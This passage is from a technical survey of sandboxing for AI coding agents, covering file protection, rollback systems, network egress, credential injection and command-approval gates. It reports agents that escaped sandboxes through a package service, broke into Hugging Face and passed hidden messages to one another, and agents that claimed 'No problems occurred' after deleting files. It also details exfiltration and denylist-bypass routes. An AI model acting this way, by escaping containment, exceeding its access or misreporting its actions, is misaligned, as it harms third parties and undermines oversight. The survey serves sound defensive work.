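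### Which files to protect, and how

Some project files make a tool on the host run a command, often without further action by the developer. The table lists the main classes of these files.

| File class | What acts on it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | The harness or Git | Block the agent's writes; ask the user before a new hook runs |
| Tool configuration, such as MCP server entries, skills and command allowlists | The harness | Block the agent's writes |
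| Rule files | The harness | Block the agent's writes |
| Editor settings and task definitions | The editor | Require approval for each change |
| Interpreters kept in the project | Editor extensions | Run the extension's search inside the sandbox |
| Git metadata | Git and the editor's Git extension | Make it read-only, wherever it is stored |
| Build scripts and tests | The developer or a build server | Review changes, or run them only in a sandbox |
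| Shell start-up files in the home directory | Every new terminal | Block all writes outside the workspace |

The strictest published advice on these files is *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team. It makes three controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary network addresses, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking the agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are. Users can't approve exceptions for configuration files and have to edit them by hand. The guidance recommends enforcing the controls through the operating system, so that they cover every process a tool call starts.

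NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the entire editor, along with its hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts. In the opening example, the extension would then run the planted interpreter inside the sandbox. This is less convenient, because the editor could no longer reach the developer's other projects or her credentials unless she gave the sandbox access to them.

Write protection suits files that an agent rarely needs to change. It can't cover build scripts and tests, because changing them is often the task. It also fails if the sandbox doesn't recognise a file it should protect, which can happen when Git keeps a project's metadata under a name other than `.git`. Nor does it protect against a malicious file that arrives with the repository. NVIDIA points out that a malicious hook configuration in a Git repository can affect everyone who clones it. The tool that reads such a file therefore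 needs its own check.

Another option is to give the agent a separate copy of the project that no host program opens. The developer keeps her editor on the original and transfers only changes she has read. Git is the obvious tool for this, but its record of what an agent did is incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Git doesn't track files outside the repository or files the project tells it to ignore, and that it keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete or overwrite.

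Projects normally tell Git to ignore the folder that holds their interpreter. If the agent and the editor share one folder, a Git diff will miss a program the agent plants there, but the editor will still find it. If the agent works in its own copy and the developer transfers changes through Git, the ignored program stays in the agent's copy. In both cases, the developer has to read the changes before a host program opens them, because some editor extensions scan folders automatically.

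### Pillar Security's findings

Over several months, Cohen and colleagues found and reproduced seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. They published the series in July 2026.

| Flaw class | Product | Remedy | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs an interpreter that the agent changed | Cursor | Apply the agent's sandbox policy to the extension | Fixed |
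| Path-based rules miss Git metadata stored under another name | Cursor | Protect the metadata wherever it is stored | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The host runs hooks defined in the workspace | Cursor | Require approval for new hooks | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The host runs an editor task that the agent wrote | Antigravity | Require approval when the agent changes host automation | Severity downgraded, no patch |
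| The sandbox allows whatever it doesn't forbid | Antigravity | Deny by default | Severity downgraded, no patch |
| An allowlist checks a command's name but not its arguments | Codex | Check the whole command and its side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| The agent can reach a privileged service outside the sandbox | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Block access to the service unless the user needs it | Fixed by Cursor only |

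The researchers classify only the first four rows of the table as workspace configuration that works as code. The others involve a weak sandbox profile, a weak allowlist and a service that the sandbox should have made unreachable, and protecting workspace files would not have fixed them. The report's summary is therefore a little too broad when it states that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

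Docker's service runs in the background on many developers' machines, outside the agent's sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that a sandbox controls which kernel operations the agent's own process can use, but not what an outside service does at the agent's request. Exploiting this flaw required network access, which Codex leaves off by default. Cursor agreed that the severity was high and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE because, it said, Codex's current permission model denies access to such services unless the user's settings explicitly allow it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation describes the risk. Pillar's summary table marks the issue as "fixed", but by Lisichkin's account only Cursor fixed it.

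Because this one flaw affected three products, the seven flaws amount to nine cases. Cursor fixed all four of its cases, and OpenAI fixed one of two. Google, which makes both Gemini CLI and Antigravity, fixed none of three. It accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because the attacks would work only if a developer first trusted a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither flaw. Google's reasoning is as weak as that in the similar replies Lee and colleagues received.

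Pillar sells software that monitors the handoff between agents and host programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' own fixes support most of the findings. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also lists the hook flaw in *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026). According to the entry, Cursor could run hook commands from a workspace without dedicated approval when an agent finished its turn, and those commands could come from a malicious project or a file the agent had created. GitHub scored the severity at 8.5 out of 10, and NVD had not made its own assessment.

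### The mount decides what a virtual machine protects

A virtual machine can expose far more of the host than the project folder. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic desktop agent that works on folders the user connects to it. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had connected one folder to a fresh session, sent one short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac without triggering a permission prompt.

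Cowork ran its agent in a Linux virtual machine under an unprivileged account created for each session, and a seccomp filter restricted the agent's system calls. But Cowork also mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine, with write access, where only the guest's root account could see it. The researchers gained access to that account through a recently disclosed flaw in the guest kernel, CVE-2026-46331. They could then reach any file on the Mac that was available to the logged-in user, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

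Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw affected about 500,000 users running local sessions on macOS. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, but the same article also describes the flaw as patched. The latest version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who choose local sessions remain exposed. The article gives no reason for Anthropic's classification, which is hard to defend because a user who connects one folder can reasonably expect the others to stay out of reach.

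The researchers didn't need the second flaw that escaping a virtual machine normally requires, because the host's files were already mounted in the guest. If Cowork had mounted only the connected folder, as SideKernel does, the same kernel flaw would have exposed that folder but not the rest of the disk.

The researchers expect more flaws of this kind in the Linux kernel, so they don't think faster patching is enough. They recommend mounting only the connected folders, or at least making the wider mount read-only. A read-only mount would stop an intruder from planting files on the Mac but not from reading the user's keys. They also suggest tightening the seccomp filter and turning off kernel features that give ordinary guest accounts access to vulnerable code.

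### Staging changes and rolling them back

Even with a well-chosen mount, the agent can damage the project itself. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access between February 2024 and March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated impact.

Among the 207 reports of harm or attack, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42% of the 207, the harm extended beyond the project. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong; one stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

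The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports and followed a planted instruction in only 21. In 77, shell commands fell outside the policies that governed the harness's own file tools. Some reports had more than one of these causes. The figures show what kinds of failure occur but not how often agents fail, since people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than an uneventful session. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, used an agent to do much of the labelling on that basis, and then reviewed its output.

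Their remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent works without asking for approval.

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside YoloFS, which covers the entire disk. Unchanged files come from the original disk.
2. When a command creates, edits, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. Later commands see the changed version.
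3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net difference between the staged files and the originals.
5. The user either commits the changes, which applies them to the real disk, or aborts the session, which discards them. The agent can't do either.

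Staging also delays when host programs receive the agent's changes. In the opening example, the editor would keep running the old interpreter until the developer committed the new one. To watch the agent's edits live, though, she has to open the staged files in her editor, which makes them as dangerous as a shared folder. A commit is safe only if her review catches any dangerous changes, so changes to hooks or interpreters need a separate warning or a rule that rejects them.

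Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage once they could see it. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. The destructive code was readable in some scripts and hidden in precompiled programs in others. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of the tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the earlier state in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, in one case after noting that a deployment script had deleted the source directory. Those changes were still in the separate store, where a user could have rejected them.

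The study is good evidence that a list of changed files helps a model catch obvious damage, but much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. A careful attacker would choose a change that looks like part of the task, and the three missed cases were changes of that kind. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how many people would have caught them.

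On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without YoloFS. Codex succeeded 100% of the time and also needed 0.4. An automated driver approved every request, so the results measure how often the tools interrupt users, not how well users decide. YoloFS added almost no overhead to ordinary reads and writes. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, the final commit of more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

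YoloFS restores files but not running programs. After a rollback, a development server may still hold the discarded file contents in memory and act on them. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores files and process memory together. It runs in a Firecracker microVM. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new one. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, from which it can quickly start another. This is fast because little changes between steps. In tests, a step altered on average about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of file data.

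| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s | Files |
| Copying the directory | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s | Files |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | Files |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms | Process memory |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Files and process memory |
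| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Files and process memory |

All the figures come from Dong and colleagues, who measured E2B and DeltaBox on the same coding workload. DeltaBox saves its state while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the 10.83 ms save doesn't delay the agent. If the system has already discarded the frozen process, restoring takes 9.29 ms instead. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for training and for search, in which an agent tries many approaches and undoes most of them. DeltaBox has no step for a person to review the changes, and Zhong and colleagues note that it doesn't show the effects of individual commands. It contributes to security by showing that rollback can be fast enough to use after every command.

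A rule can also make the decision in place of a person. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. The prototype runs commands on a safe list directly and blocks those on a dangerous list. For any other command, it copies the project, runs the command and checks the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The prototype restores the copy if the command reports failure and otherwise keeps the changes.

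This rule handles accidents, such as a package installation that fails halfway, but it doesn't protect against attacks, because a hostile program can do its damage and then report success. Zhong and colleagues designed all 11 of their damaging tasks to look like routine work, and an exit code wouldn't show that the tasks had deleted files.

Yan reports a perfect record, but the test was small. It covered ten scenarios, with 20 attempts in each of four categories, on a 250 MB Python project. The model had about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial agents. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but in the paper's timings a package installation slowed from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or about 39%. Most of the delay came from copying the project, which newer designs such as YoloFS and DeltaBox avoid.

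### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the disk does not affect anything that has left the machine. If the test suite has already sent the developer's SSH key to a stranger, she has to replace the key on every computer that accepts it. If the agent has pushed a commit to the shared repository, her colleagues may have downloaded it.

YoloFS therefore controls reading separately from writing. When a command tries to open a file with no settled rule, such as a key in the home directory, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the process name. The user can allow or deny that one access, or set a rule for later ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. This prompt is more informative than one that shows only an ordinary build command, but the user still has to know which files are secret.

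For changes on other machines, Yan suggests compensating transactions, which are new actions that counteract earlier ones. If the agent has started a cloud server and a later check fails, the sandbox would shut the server down through the provider. This requires a reverse operation for every action the agent can take, and some actions have none. For example, the agent can't undo an email once the recipient has read it.

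*Cordon* (2026), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that instead keeps outside actions pending alongside the staged files, then commits or discards everything together. This suits an email or a push to a repository, which can usually wait until the end of a task. It is less useful when the agent needs an answer before it can continue, as when it fetches documentation or downloads a package. Those requests have to leave the machine during the task, and any of them can carry data out.

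## Network access and credentials

To install the missing package in the running example, the agent has to contact a package registry, an outside server that stores published packages. A hostile line in the test suite might also contact an outside server, to send an attacker the developer's source code. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a process can contact, has to allow the first request and refuse the second. Tuttle (2026), writing for the hosting company Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that hostile code with open network access can send data out without escaping a microVM.

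### From a name to a connection

The package manager fetches the package over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, in four steps.

1. It asks a name server for the numerical address that belongs to the registry's domain name. This is a DNS lookup.
2. It opens a connection to that address.
3. The two ends set up TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses. The package manager's first message normally gives the registry's domain name in readable form, and the registry proves with a certificate that it controls that name.
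4. The package manager sends the request itself, now encrypted. The request has a method (such as fetching or submitting), a path, headers that may hold a password or key, and sometimes a body.

Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in microVMs, puts its firewall on the host, so even a program with full control of the microVM can't switch it off. Linux redirects every DNS query and outbound TCP connection through the firewall. Before connecting to an outside server, the firewall checks the domain name in the first TLS message against the permitted domains and the destination's address against the address rules. A proxy that programs use only if their settings tell them to is much weaker, because a hostile program can ignore the settings and connect directly unless something else blocks that route.

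DNS lookups need their own control. A name server that doesn't know an answer passes the query on, eventually to a server that the domain's owner runs, so the requested name can carry data to that owner. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), the security firm BeyondTrust found that the sandbox mode of Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents, let DNS queries out even though it was supposed to have no network access. Amazon called the behaviour intended and advised customers who need complete isolation to use a private-network mode and a DNS firewall. The advice is sound, but customers can reasonably expect a mode without network access to block DNS lookups too.

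Products still differ in how they restrict DNS. Vercel's firewall normally filters DNS lookups by the same domain rules as connections, but blocks them all when a policy permits no destinations. In E2B, one of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, traffic to the permitted name servers stays open when a user filters by domain, according to the company.

### What a proxy can verify

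A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can see the destination's address, the domain name in the first TLS message, and the timing and volume of the data, but not the path, headers or body of a request. To read those, it has to terminate TLS by answering in the registry's place with its own certificate. The package manager accepts this certificate because the operator has told the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority, which signed it. The proxy then reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real registry. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) both create a separate authority for each sandbox.

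| Filter | What it compares | What it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The destination's numerical address | Any protocol, fixed servers and private networks | Which of several sites at a shared address the request is for |
| Domain name | The name in the first TLS message, or in an unencrypted web request | Services whose addresses change | What the request does, and which application behind the name answers it |
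| Request content | The method, path and headers, and the body if the proxy inspects it | One operation on one service | Whether a permitted operation serves the developer or an attacker |

Vercel's domain rules don't narrow its address rules, so code can connect directly to any address in a permitted range without a domain check. A developer who permits a wide range to get one tool working may therefore make the domain list ineffective without noticing. E2B can check domain names only for web traffic on the two standard ports, and applies only address rules to all other traffic.

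The name in the first TLS message also doesn't have to match the name inside the encrypted request. On infrastructure that many sites share, a mismatched request may reach a site that the operator never approved. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. Vercel recommends allowing narrow, single-purpose names, or terminating TLS where the risk matters.

If the proxy terminated TLS on every connection, it would have access to all passwords and source code sent through it in readable form, which would make it a valuable target. Programs that accept only one particular certificate would also stop working. Vercel decrypts only traffic to domains for which the operator has written a rule about the request. This is a reasonable compromise if the operator writes such rules for every service that accepts uploads.

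### Data leaving through an approved site

Suppose the developer allows access to the site that hosts her repository, because the agent has to read bug reports and push the repair there. The attacker can open an account on the same site. If the test suite uploads her source code to the attacker's repository, a domain filter allows the upload because the domain is approved. Cloud storage has the same weakness, since one domain can serve many customers.

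A content filter can restrict uploads to the path of the user's own repository, but if that repository is public, anything committed to it is published. A request that only fetches a page can also leak data, because the program can put the data in the path it requests, which the server's owner can see. An SSH key is small enough to fit into a handful of such requests, so limits on volume probably won't catch someone copying one, though they do catch someone copying a database.

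In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents left messages for one another on an internal package service, first in files and later in folder names. The early messages required no software flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the service. Hostile code can send data out through any destination if it controls part of what is sent there and an attacker can read that part. Keeping the most valuable data out of the sandbox is easier than finding every such channel.

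### Adding the secret outside the sandbox

To push the repair, the agent needs a token, a string that proves to the hosting site that the developer has authorised the request. If the harness puts the token in a file or an environment variable, every program in the sandbox, including the hostile test, can read it. Anyone who copies the token can use it from any computer, long after the sandbox has stopped.

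With credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token, and the agent sends its push without it. The proxy terminates TLS, checks the destination and any rules about the path or method, adds the token to the header and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. Prasakis's SideKernel handles the developer's Claude credentials in much the same way. Cloudflare's version can look up a different secret for each sandbox, and an operator can replace a secret without changing the sandbox that uses it.

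In the running example, injection prevents the test suite from finding the token and sending it to a stranger, but the test suite can still send a push of its own. The proxy can identify which sandbox sent a request, but it can't determine whether the agent or a hostile test wrote it, or whether the agent was following a planted instruction. It adds the token in each case. The attacker could add a malicious commit to the repository or, if the token and the proxy's rules allow it, read the developer's other private projects. Tuttle therefore recommends matching rules that allow, for instance, submitting a result to one address without allowing any reads from the same service.

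The proxy also hides only the secret it adds. If an injected token can create more tokens, the site's reply can bring a new one into the sandbox, so the injected token should lack that permission. The agent also must not be able to influence the rules that decide where the secret goes. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, fixed in version 0.55.0, that let a malicious add-on send a developer's real keys to an attacker.

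### Short lives and narrow scopes

An expiry time limits how long a stolen token works, while a narrow scope limits what anyone can do with it.

| Arrangement | If hostile code copies the token | What a hijacked agent can do in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, broad token | It works anywhere until someone revokes it | Anything the developer's account allows |
| Short-lived token | It works anywhere until it expires | Anything the account allows, until expiry |
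| Narrow token | It works anywhere, for the permitted operations | The permitted operations |
| Short-lived token tied to a key on one device | It works until expiry, and the thief can't renew it | Anything the token allows |
| Injected token | There is nothing to copy | Any request the proxy approves |

Short expiry times help most when a secret leaks and nobody notices. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, and the users' accounts still had permission to write to the platform. A short expiry time would have made most old leaks of that kind harmless. It helps much less against hostile code already running, which can use a token seconds after finding it.

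Another flaw in Amazon's AgentCore exposed temporary credentials with too broad a scope. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, researchers at Zenity Labs found that a single prompt could make an agent reveal its credentials. Their default role gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. Amazon had blocked this way of obtaining the credentials by February 2026 but did not reduce the excessive permissions until September.

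A newer approach ties a token to a device. Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026) describes how this works for browser logins. The device's secure hardware holds a private key, and the browser must prove that it has the key each time it renews a short-lived cookie. Vercel is working on a related method for its command-line tool, which is closer to how a coding agent logs in. As with injection, a thief gains little by using the stolen token on another device, but a hijacked agent on the original device keeps its authority.

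These measures work best together when the developer pushes code. The proxy can inject a token that expires with the session and only permits writing to one branch of one repository, so a colleague still has to review the change before it reaches the main version. Capabilities provide similarly narrow permissions beyond network services by granting a named operation on a named resource.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

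In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

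The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They obtained software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself so that sandboxes would not contact public registries. This arrangement is common and sensible, but the service itself could reach the internet.

Agents had already exploited this difference. In May, agents in training runs used a flaw in the service to get online. In June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service because it renewed a token without properly checking its signature. GitLab's August post *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* identifies that flaw as CVE-2026-65616, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5. It removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By the next day,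 agents were reaching the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the approved package service. GitLab classes the flaw that made this possible as server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets a server to send requests on the caller's behalf.

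Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks, and between July 11 and 13 they broke in using exposed credentials and flaws in the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, describes the failure of a separate boundary, between user-uploaded files and the machines that process them. A malicious dataset ran code on one of those machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face closed the routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

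OpenAI first cut off outbound access from these research sandboxes, removed the package service and required microVMs. Stronger isolation alone would have left the package service as a route to the internet. To address this, the company's longer-term design places two independent layers of network control around high-risk workloads and bars indirect internet access through other services.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning on June 27, and staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of missed warnings. Monitoring can limit the damage from a network flaw only if someone is prepared to stop the work after an alert.

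Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) caution in *Benchmark Contamination* that a single disclosed event with relaxed safeguards supports no conclusion about intent or how often such escapes happen. The incident is still relevant to network design, because agents found another flaw in a service with wide reach almost immediately after OpenAI repaired the known ones.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

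On October 12, 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a way to get data past Vercel Sandbox's network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the flaw involves how servers check certificates. Code in the sandbox could present a specially made certificate to an approved server. While processing the certificate, that server could contact another server chosen by the attacker and send it data. The firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself connected only to the approved server.

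Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer her request for comment, so this account comes from AIR alone. When Smalley's article appeared on October 13, users had no fix. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though Hoffman could not rule it out.

He also thought the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there while Vercel was offering researchers a $1 million reward pool for breaking the sandbox, a programme that closed on September 1. AIR sells AI security and has an interest in alarming customers, but the problem it describes is real. Vercel controls the firewall but not what an approved server does next. Until a fix arrives, customers can permit fewer servers, and those servers' operators can refuse to contact addresses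 named in a certificate they don't trust.

### What an allowlist entry grants

A sandbox that can send requests to a server can also reach other systems through it if those requests influence what the server sends elsewhere. This can happen through an ordinary feature, such as one that fetches a URL for the user, or through a flaw. Since nobody can prove that a large service has no flaws, a careful operator should assume that adding a service to the allowlist lets the sandbox reach whatever that service can reach.

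GitLab states a slightly weaker rule, that the sandbox can reach whatever is reachable from any destination it can take over. This fits the OpenAI incident, but the certificate flaw did not require anyone to take over the approved server, which only had to make one request.

The stronger rule is better used to compare allowlist entries. Taken literally, it would make every allowlist useless, because almost any public server can contact the rest of the internet. For example, a file store that answers requests but can't open its own connections is a safer entry than a package service with a full internet connection, an administration panel and a plug-in system.

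The rule makes package installation harder. Tuttle recommends allowing access to the package registry during a trusted setup phase and blocking it before untrusted code runs, and Vercel lets an operator change the policy without restarting the sandbox. But in the running example, the agent discovers that a package is missing only after it has run the test suite, and a hostile test may still be running in the background when registry access is restored. The setup phase can't be fully trusted either, because packages run their own setup scripts. It is safer to install the package in a fresh sandbox that holds no secrets or source code, then copy the result into the offline sandbox. This takes longer, and someone has to build and maintain the process.

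A company can keep an internal package service but restrict it. GitLab advises blocking the administration and token routes that clients never need for downloads, limiting the service's outbound connections to the registries it serves, monitoring for unusual traffic, and defending the service as if it faced the public internet. Limiting outbound connections matters most because it still helps after an attacker has taken over the service. It also makes some installations fail, since certain packages download extra files from other sites.

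Tests that call a payment company or a shared database fail offline, so the developer has to maintain a local substitute or allow access to a test account with a narrowly scoped token. A blocked connection can also mislead the agent about whether its repair worked. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can read the domain name, so a blocked connection may look successful from inside the sandbox.

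OpenAI's investigation suggests another reason to avoid leaving an agent stuck. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents were research models with reduced safeguards and a lot of time, so an ordinary coding agent may behave much better. Still, a harness that blocks a download should tell the agent that the block is deliberate and let it stop and ask for the package. The request then has to be approved or refused, either by a person or under a rule.

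## Approving commands: lists, prompts and automatic review

Before running a shell command, a harness can compare the command's text with lists, ask the user, or ask a second language model whether the command is safe. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how agents such as Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode combine these checks. The harness refuses a command that matches a denylist, runs one that matches an allowlist, and sends everything else to the user or a reviewing model.

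| Gate | Input | Decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | The text of the command | Refuse, run, or pass to the next gate | A command with different text but the same effect gets past a denylist, or an allowlist entry permits more than its author meant |
| User | The text in the prompt, and what she remembers of the task | Allow once, allow from now on, or refuse | She approves out of habit, or can't tell what the command will do |
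| Reviewing model | The command, the user's requests and part of the session | Run, or refuse with a reason | It treats a vague request as consent, or mistakes hostile code for routine work |

### Why matching text is weak

A list entry describes how a command is written without describing the effects that could make it harmful. Many programs on an ordinary Linux system can read, overwrite or delete a file, so a denylist protects the file only if it covers all of them.

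Chen and Lin measured how often denylists have gaps. They searched GitHub for project settings files with denylists for Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They found lists for Claude Code in 24,453 repositories and, to save time, took a random sample of 1,000. With 136 lists for Codex and 573 for OpenCode, they had 1,709 lists containing 13,332 rules. They left out agents that keep such lists in the user's home directory, since those files don't reach GitHub. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so the results mostly describe small projects.

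The researchers considered seven effects on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For each program on a standard Debian system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the manual and proposed arguments that might produce one of these effects. A validator then ran the command in a sandbox and checked the result. To test for reading, for example, it put a random string in a file and looked for that string in the command's output. If a command failed, the model could revise it up to five times. The same procedure showed which effects each list's blocked commands would have had. If a list blocked one command with a given effect but not another, the researchers counted the list as fragile for that effect.

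Across the seven effects on the file, a reported 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block an effect missed at least one working command. This range doesn't measure how many commands a typical list misses or how often attacks succeed. The rate varies with the effect on the file, not with the "bypass class" as Rashidi says.

The validation is convincing because each missed command actually produced the effect. The inference about what developers wanted is weaker. A developer who blocks one deletion command may only want to prevent a common accident. The study also treats a list that blocks code execution as an attempt to block the file effects that such code could have, which probably raises the rates. But the model can't have found every missed command, so the lists have more gaps than the study counted.

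Chen and Lin found that list authors tend to miss less popular programs. They also found that programs with several of the seven effects got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs with only one. They interpret this as a sign that list authors deliberately leave out versatile programs. But a program with several effects has more chances to get past a list, so the difference could arise without that choice.

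To block reading fully, an author would have to add 217 commands to a list on average, and many of them have legitimate uses in a coding session. Chen and Lin found that even Claude Code's built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code omitted a common utility with that ability. They reported the gap to Anthropic.

### Allowlists, and rules about effects

An allowlist fails more safely, because any command its author didn't think of goes to the user or the reviewing model. But some permitted programs can run anything. Allowing a language interpreter allows every program written in that language, and allowing a build tool allows whatever the project's build files specify.

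Such entries are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which it describes as nearly equivalent. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of Codex documentation, recommends allowing a precise command, such as one tool's test function, rather than a whole interpreter.

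That advice reduces accidents but doesn't stop the hostile test in the running example, because the agent constantly needs the test command and the developer has good reason to allow it.

A sandbox restricts what a command can do instead of checking its text, so it can stop that test from reading the SSH key no matter which command started the test. But it can't determine whether the user wanted a permitted change, such as a deletion in the workspace, so YoloFS holds changes for review.

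Some rules don't fit either approach. Developers often write security rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's rule file, but Anthropic explains that this text only influences what the model attempts, not what the harness allows. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of such rules. That estimate is too high, because human annotators confirmed only about 35% of the classifier's matches. A pattern can block a named command, but it can't inspect a commit for secrets or enforce a rule that depends on the state of another system. Formal policies can express some of these conditions.

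Text lists are still worth keeping for a few dangerous commands that an agent never needs. Anthropic says Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Such lists guard against mistakes, but they can't be relied on to stop an attacker, who can choose a command that isn't listed.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article gives a figure of 97%. Chen and Lin conclude from the 93% figure that asking the user has become little better than allowing the command. The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

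Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

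Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, where people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have understood the commands they read, and others may not have cared, because the test environment held none of their own code. Developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with its own product.

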